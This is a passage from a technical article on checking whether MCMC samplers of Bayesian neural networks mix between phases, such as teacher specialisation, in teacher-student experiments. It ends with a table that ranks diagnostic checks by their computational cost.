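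At low temperature and with few examples, chains started near the teacher also had an error on new data below the Bayes-optimal error, which no estimator can beat on average in the limit of large networks. Pérez Ortiz and colleagues attribute this to the chains not having had enough time to move away from the teacher. Checking a run against a known bound can reveal poor mixing even when the run otherwise looks stable.

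*Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to study wider networks, with half as many hidden units as inputs. With ReLU units and equal output weights, chains stayed in the specialised phase when started at the teacher and stayed out of it when started at random. With a smoother activation function, chains reached the specialised phase from both kinds of start.

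They also measured how long randomly started chains took to specialise as the number of inputs grew. An exponential law fitted the times better than a power law when the output weights were all equal or were randomly $+1$ or $-1$. The evidence was inconclusive for Gaussian output weights. Where the exponential law holds, specialisation will seem to disappear above some network size if every network is run for the same length of time. This is the same freezing effect, with network size varied instead of sample size.

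Chains started near the solution can confirm what a phase looks like without confirming that it dominates the posterior. *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks* (2026) predicts how many of the teacher's hidden units a student will recover. Its chains started with that many units copied from the teacher and the rest random. The measured overlaps matched the theory, but the paper notes that this does not validate the predicted number.

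Simulated data also allow an exact test of the sampler. If the analyst draws the teacher from the prior and generates the data from the model, the teacher is also a draw from the posterior. Over many such datasets, each phase's average posterior probability must therefore equal its prior probability. If the sampler gives a different average, it is faulty. The test provides little evidence about how the sampler handles rare phases or a real dataset unlike the simulated ones.

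### When all the starts agree

Agreement between chains with different starting points is good evidence of mixing only if the chains have crossed between phases in both directions. Crossings in only one direction still give a limit on the odds. Suppose chains started in A move to B after about 500 steps on average, while chains started in B run for 60,000 steps in total without leaving. The rate of leaving B is then probably below $3/60{,}000$ per step, so the odds in favour of B are probably at least 40 to 1.

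Agreement between chains is evidence only about the phases they have visited. In one case that Pérez Ortiz and colleagues analysed, the theory had three solutions above a certain amount of data: the symmetric one, the specialised one and one in which the student memorises the data without resembling the teacher. Two chains that settled in the same solution would give no evidence about the other two. Chains from every starting point could also miss a narrow phase, like the spike that tempering misses.

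The checks below are ordered roughly by how much computation they take relative to a single sweep. Each claim assumes that the crossing stays in place, or the runs agree, during the check.

| Check | Extra cost | Claim that it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Plot the loss and order parameter along every chain | Almost none | The chains crossed between phases, or stayed where they started |
| Compute R-hat and effective sample size for the loss and the phase indicator | Almost none | The chains agree on the phases that they visited |
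| Move the threshold that separates the phases | Almost none | Borderline draws do not create the crossing |
| Plot the energy histogram and look for two peaks | Almost none | The draws contain two groups with different energies |
| Run gradient descent from a sample of draws | Small | The labels match the solutions near the draws |
| Compute MALA acceptance probabilities along the chain | Some full-dataset evaluations | Step-size error is small where the chain went |
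| Change $\gamma$, for a localised chain | One or two more runs at each size checked | The Gaussian term does not set the position of the jump |
| Start in every known phase at a few sample sizes | One set of runs per phase | The chains mix between the known phases at those sizes |
| Halve the step size | About twice the sweep, for the same total movement | Finite steps do not create the crossing |
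| Double the batch size | Up to twice the sweep | Minibatch noise does not create the crossing |
| Sweep in both directions | Twice the sweep | The occupancy curve does not depend on the starting phase |
| Lengthen every run tenfold | Ten times the sweep | The crossing is not a freezing point, unless the barrier is steep |
| Compute each phase's free energy by thermodynamic integration | A ladder of temperatures for each phase | One known phase outweighs another by a measured amount, even if no chain crosses |
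| Repeat the analysis on many datasets simulated from the prior | Many sweeps | The sampler gives correct average occupancies on data of that kind |
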